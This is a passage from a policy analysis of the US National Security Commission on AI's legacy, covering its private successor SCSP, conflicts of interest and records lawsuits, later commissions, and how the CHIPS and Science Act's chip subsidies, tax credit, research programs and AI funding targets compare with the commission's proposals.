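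Bajraktari told the senators in 2023 that SCSP was carrying forward the commission's "mission and work". The continuity is plain in the requests for $32 billion for civilian AI research, money for the National AI Research Resource, and the White House council. But Congress did not create SCSP or ask it for anything, and no agency has to answer its recommendations, whereas section 247 required the Pentagon to answer the commission's. Tax law also limits private foundations' lobbying. They may publish nonpartisan analysis and give technical advice when a committee asks for it in writing, but they generally cannot pay staff to press for a particular bill. SCSP would therefore find it harder to draft amendments and find sponsors for them, as the commission did.

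In return, SCSP has no closing date, chooses its own subjects and does not depend on Congress for its budget. It can also make grants, and gave one to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute for a tracker showing which countries lead in critical technologies.

### Conflicts of interest and open records

Critics objected that the commission gave people from the technology industry a large say in how the government would spend money on technology. Four commissioners came from companies that sold cloud computing, and the commission recommended that the government pay for much more of it. Schmidt drew the most attention. In October 2022 Eamon Javers of CNBC reported that Schmidt and related entities had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, told CNBC that this was a conflict of interest, even if it was legal.

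Schmidt's spokesperson replied that Schmidt had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any. Congress had wanted members who knew the technology, and in 2018 many of those people worked for companies or invested in them. Both points are fair, but outsiders still could not compare a commissioner's holdings with the recommendations, because part-time members of federal advisory bodies generally file their financial disclosures confidentially. There is no evidence that the investments changed the commission's advice.

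The commission's early secrecy made such checks even harder. It held its first meetings in private, and in September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued for access to its records and meetings. The government argued that the commission was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington ruled that December that it was, because Congress had set it up as an independent establishment in the executive branch.

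EPIC also relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to meet in public and publish their papers. The government argued that a body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission was both and had to obey both laws. The commission opened its full meetings to the public starting that July, after it had published its interim report and first memo.

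Neither law applies to SCSP. As a private foundation, it must file a public tax return listing its assets, grants and senior salaries, which is more than many advocacy groups disclose. But the return does not cover Schmidt's personal investments, and the public has no right to see SCSP's correspondence or attend its meetings. Schmidt presented the project as a way of giving back, since federal research money had paid for part of his graduate work. That may well be his motive, but SCSP still recommends public spending in fields where he invests.

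### Later official bodies

The commission has no legal successor. Congress has since created two bodies with related tasks, but it did not transfer the commission's mandate to either.

Section 1091 of the 2022 defense act established the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary body that shares much of the AI commission's design and has Schmidt as a member. Four of its members are sitting legislators, as on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission: Senators Todd Young, who chairs it, and Alex Padilla, and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. Its final report, in April 2025, recommended at least $15 billion in funding over five years. By that September, members of Congress had introduced about half of its recommendations as bills, and more than a dozen became law in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The commission is part of the legislative branch, so the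 Freedom of Information Act, which EPIC had used, does not apply to it.

The 2026 act also created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes it as a group of senior defense officials who are to forecast AI's direction, assess what adversaries are doing, and plan for advanced systems such as artificial general intelligence. The Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that the committee must work out what resources the Pentagon will need. The act does not define artificial general intelligence, although an earlier draft described it as systems that could match or exceed people at most mental tasks. Because its members come from inside the department, the committee is more like the emerging-technology steering committee that the AI commission proposed in 2020 than the commission itself.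 The authority for that earlier committee lapsed 14 months before Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up this one.

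## The CHIPS and Science Act: chip subsidies and research funding

The commission's most expensive proposals, on computer chips and civilian research, needed appropriations, which a defense act cannot supply. Congress took up both subjects in the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2022. Its first division appropriated funds for chip factories and chip research and created a tax credit for chipmakers. Its second division set higher spending ceilings for the science agencies but left the funding to later appropriations acts. The commission got much of what it wanted on chips, where others had already written the legislation, but far less on research.

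### Chip programs without money

In its first memo, in March 2020, the commission treated chips mainly as a problem of secure supply. It warned that the country had no domestic plants able to make and package the most advanced chips at scale, which left the government and its contractors dependent on foreign factories. It requested sums that were small by the industry's standards, including $50 million for a prototype that would package AI chips together with memory, $20 million for a prize competition, and an increase in annual funding for the main chip program at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, from roughly $250–300 million to $500 million.

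The commissioners wanted Congress to use the 2021 defense act to require a national microelectronics strategy within 180 days. They also wanted the Pentagon to study whether the country needed a microelectronics laboratory, which could help start-ups that struggled to pay for design tools and test chips. They did not request factory subsidies or a tax credit in the memo.

The subsidies began with the CHIPS for America Act, which Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, introduced in the House on June 11, 2020. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced a companion bill. The House bill, *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America Act* (2020), combined a tax credit, a research program at NIST and federal grants to states and cities that offered chipmakers their own incentives. Each grant had to be worth at least as much as the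 local incentive, and the Commerce Department would take the grant back if the factory was unfinished after five years.

House leaders referred the bill to six committees, one more than Stefanik's bill had gone to in 2018. Its sponsors turned to the annual defense bill, as she had, and that summer both chambers added versions of it to their defense bills. The final act let Commerce pay companies directly for building or expanding chip plants (section 9902). Section 9906 required a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a packaging program, research at NIST and an industry advisory committee. The act left out the tax credit, probably because other committees handle tax law. None of the programs had any money.

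The factory grants are grade 2 because McCaul, Matsui and their Senate partners wrote them and the commission endorsed them later. The national strategy on microelectronics research, which section 9906 requires, fits grade 1, the commission's own proposal, better. The commissioners asked for it more than two months before the House bill appeared, though they built on a 2017 report from President Obama's science advisers, which they cited. A White House subcommittee published the strategy in March 2024, more than three years after the defense act became law.

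The technology center resembles the laboratory the commission had in mind, since the statute assigns it research and prototyping and gives it an investment fund for start-ups. But the commission asked only for a study, while Congress ordered an institution run jointly with industry. The provision therefore fits grade 3, which means it has the same aim but uses a different instrument.

### Paying for the factories

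In its final report, two months after the defense act became law, the commission urged Congress to fund the programs. It asked for about $12 billion over five years for chip research and for a refundable investment tax credit of 40 percent, the rate in the CHIPS for America bills. Congress did not supply the money until August 2022, when it appropriated $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The research funding was close to the commission's request, but it went to programs that others had drafted, so it too belongs in grade 2.

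By mid-July 2026 Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, 33 of them for making chips. It had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026. Most companies receive their money as they reach agreed milestones.

Commerce made an exception for Intel in August 2025. It dropped the milestones that Intel had not yet reached and agreed to treat the company's six projects as complete once it had spent $7.865 billion, the full value of its awards, which it had already done. In return the government took 9.9 percent of Intel's shares, worth $8.9 billion at the time and $44.6 billion by July 2026. The public has made a large paper profit, but Commerce can no longer withhold payments if Intel's factories run late.

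Later awards have moved away from chip factories. Of the nine projects Commerce added between August 2025 and July 2026, five belong to USA Rare Earth, which is building a mine and processing plant in Texas and expanding metal and magnet production in two other states.

In its first memo, the commission backed an idea from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for a commercial chip plant with a separate secure line for government chips. A plant for the government alone would have cost about $20 billion. In 2024 Congress told Commerce to set aside $3.5 billion of the $39 billion in factory money for a "Secure Enclave" program to supply advanced chips to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The program has the same aim as the plant the commission backed, which makes it grade 3 at most, and the intelligence office had the idea before the commission did.

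### The tax credit

A refundable investment tax credit gives a company back part of what it invests, in cash if the company owes too little tax to use the credit. This suits chipmakers, which may spend billions of dollars on a plant years before it earns anything. The credit also doesn't need annual appropriations. Any company that meets the conditions can claim it, whereas the Commerce Department chooses who receives a grant.

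Congress based the enacted credit on a 2021 bill from Senators Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*. The rate was 25 percent for property placed in service, meaning ready for use, after December 31, 2022. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax law of July 4, 2025, raised it to 35 percent. The higher rate applies to property placed in service after December 31, 2025, according to the statutory note on CounselStack.

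On $10 billion of eligible investment, a 40 percent credit is worth $4 billion, a 25 percent credit $2.5 billion and a 35 percent credit $3.5 billion. The gap between the proposal and the law changes over time because the 2020 bill would have phased out its credit. The table assumes that a company spends $10 billion on equipment and starts using it in the same year.

| Year | Credit under the 2020 bill | Credit under the enacted law |
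|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion (40%) | $2.5 billion (25%) |
| 2024 | $4 billion (40%) | $2.5 billion (25%) |
| 2025 | $3 billion (30%) | $2.5 billion (25%) |
| 2026 | $2 billion (20%) | $3.5 billion (35%) |
| 2027, if construction began by the end of 2026 | None | $3.5 billion (35%) |

A company that invested $10 billion every year from 2023 to 2026 would have received $13 billion under the bill and $11 billion under the law. If it also invested $10 billion in 2027, its total would still be $13 billion under the bill but would rise to $14.5 billion under the law. The bill would have paid companies to build quickly, while the law now pays the most to plants that open late. The credit is a grade 2 provision. Legislators created its basic design, and its rates came from two later bargains that did not adopt the commission's 40 percent.

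Under current law, property qualifies for the credit only if its construction begins by December 31, 2026. The 2025 tax law did not change that date, according to Thomson Reuters' *bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension expansion*. Crapo and Wyden, now the Finance Committee's chairman and senior Democrat, called for an extension in August 2026. In November, Cornyn and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill to extend the deadline, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

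Park Ji-eun (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that the bill would add five years to the credit. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants six. He argues that companies need a reliable credit more than a high rate for a short time, because a plant takes years to site, permit and build.

Companies have announced more than 160 chip projects, worth over $825 billion, since the 2022 act, but the announcements do not show what they would have built without help. The tax credit's effect is also hard to separate from that of the grants because, as GAO found, Commerce considered each applicant's expected credit when setting the size of its grant.

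### Chip research after the cancellations

The factory program has continued under President Trump, but most of the research programs have stopped or started over. By July 2026 Commerce had canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress appropriated. It had spent $506.8 million, about 5 percent of the appropriation. More than two-thirds of that spending went to research inside the government, where NIST began 65 projects on measuring and testing chips. NIST has finished one and is continuing the other 64.

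Nearly all of the canceled money was for the National Semiconductor Technology Center. The Commerce Department had awarded the nonprofit Natcast $7.4 billion to run the center. Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities and chose NY Creates, another nonprofit, to operate an $825 million facility for research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on chips.

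In August 2025 Commerce told Natcast that its creation had violated federal law and that the agreement was void. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money, but $64.1 million went to closing costs such as leases, and GAO estimates that at least two years of planning time were lost.

Commerce issued a new charter in April 2026 and now intends to run the center itself. The statute calls for the Defense and Energy departments and the NSF to take part. In May, officials told the auditors they had not yet approached any of the three.

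The packaging program is in a similar state. Packaging connects several chips so that they work as one, and it matters more as transistors get harder to shrink. In January 2025 Commerce awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University. It terminated one award in April 2026 before paying anything. Another recipient got about $11.3 million, then completed further milestones without payment and stopped work in February 2026. The third has received nothing. As of mid-July, Commerce was still deciding whether to change or cancel the other two awards.

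Commerce also ended a $285 million award for an institute on digital twins, which are computer models of factories that engineers keep updated to match the real ones. The industry advisory committee lapsed in November 2025 when Commerce did not renew it.

Officials said the changes reflected the administration's priorities. Since September 2025 they have used the research money for three new awards, totaling $900 million, to companies working on light sources for chipmaking, AI for finding new materials, and chips for harsh environments. The government will receive equity through all three. Another nine preliminary awards, worth about $2 billion, are for quantum computing. Some of this work may succeed, but it does not replace a shared research center, and Commerce has not publicly explained how the awards fit the programs in the statute. GAO recommended plans and timetables for the center,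 the packaging program and the advisory committee, and Commerce agreed to all three.

SCSP, the commission's private successor, published its *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* in 2023 as part of a series of plans for keeping the American lead in key technologies. The plan came out 15 months after the CHIPS and Science Act, too late to affect the law. But the act's programs were still taking shape, so the plan could still influence how the Commerce Department spent the money. The people it credits include Nick Harris, founder of a company that makes photonic chips, which use light to carry data. The commission had listed photonics as a research priority in 2020.

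### A new agency or a new directorate

The commission's largest institutional proposal was a National Technology Foundation. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, describes an independent agency alongside the NSF, with a director and a supervisory board appointed by the president. The NSF mainly supports basic science, while the new agency would support the costlier stage between a laboratory result and a product. It would give grants to companies as well as universities, run test facilities and prize competitions, and have a unit modeled on DARPA, whose program managers can back risky projects on their own judgment. The agency's budget would grow to about $20 billion by fiscal year 2026. The commissioners did not want any of the money to come from the NSF's budget.

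Congress already had a different plan, the Endless Frontier Act. Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young and Representatives Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher had introduced it in May 2020, more than nine months before the commission's final report. The bill would have renamed the NSF the National Science and Technology Foundation and given it a technology directorate with $100 billion over five years. It listed ten fields for the directorate to concentrate on, which cover all eight technologies the commission later chose for its agency.

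After two years of negotiation, the plan became the Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) directorate, which Congress wrote into law in the 2022 act. The NSF had already set up the directorate in March 2022, five months before the act, and marked its fourth anniversary in March 2026. TIP has much the same purpose as the commission's agency, including moving technology from the laboratory to the market. It is therefore a grade 3 result, but Congress took the instrument from the Endless Frontier Act.

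A separate agency could have hired and taken risks in its own way, without having to persuade the NSF, which was built around academic science. But it would have needed a new headquarters, staff and budget line, and the commissioners admitted that creating it would be hard. A directorate within the NSF could start within months, but it has to compete with the rest of the NSF for money.

The bigger difference was scale. The act authorized $16.2 billion for TIP over five years, an average of $3.24 billion a year, or about one-sixth of what the commission wanted for its agency. Congress has appropriated far less. *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF's TIP Directorate to Make America More Competitive* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, puts the authorization at $20 billion and the appropriation at only $410 million. The $410 million may cover a single year, since ITIF requests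 $1 billion for the next one. Even at $1 billion a year, TIP would receive less than a third of the authorized total over five years.

TIP has kept its political support. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 named it as one of three NSF priorities, along with AI and quantum information science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. TIP also survived a reorganization of the whole agency, and the NSF budget request for 2027 still lists it as a directorate.

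NSF as a whole may shrink, however. Congress gave it $8.75 billion for 2026, less than half of what the commission had wanted for the new foundation alone. For 2027, the president requested $4 billion and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). With $4 billion, TIP could grow only by taking money from other research, which the commission had hoped to avoid.

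### The $32 billion target

The commission also set a target for all civilian AI research, whichever agency paid for it. *Accelerating AI Innovation* called on Congress to double the annual total until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026, from a baseline of about $1 billion in 2020. Five doublings turn $1 billion into $32 billion, so the path ran from $2 billion in 2022 to $4 billion, $8 billion, $16 billion and finally $32 billion. (Doubling every year from 2020 would have produced $64 billion by 2026, so the commissioners must have counted the first increase from 2021.)

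The government spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a research brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. That was about a fifth of the $16 billion the commission had proposed, but more than three times the 2020 figure, or growth of about 27 percent a year. Some of the increase may come from agencies labeling more of their work as AI, because the government only began counting this research across agencies in 2019.

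The target is a clear grade 4. The CHIPS and Science Act raised the funding ceilings for science agencies but did not commit Congress to $32 billion for AI. In May 2024, after the commission had ended, a bipartisan group of four senators led by Schumer endorsed the figure as a goal, without a bill to provide the money.

A funding target that doubles every year is hard to meet when Congress sets research budgets annually. The 2022 act appropriated the chip money years in advance, and companies can claim the tax credit without asking an appropriations committee. Research agencies, however, have to compete for their budgets every year, and the commission was asking for one field's share to grow sixteenfold between 2022 and 2026. Universities and laboratories probably also could not have hired enough qualified people to spend the money well that quickly.

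Private investment has also weakened the case for spending exactly $32 billion. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, far more than anything the commission proposed for the government. CSIS argues that companies concentrate on late-stage research and products, and that public money is still needed for work with little immediate return, such as privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of how AI systems reach their outputs). That is a good argument for spending more than $3.3 billion, but not for $32 billion in particular, and CSIS accepts that the original target may no longer be feasible while federal research budgets are falling.
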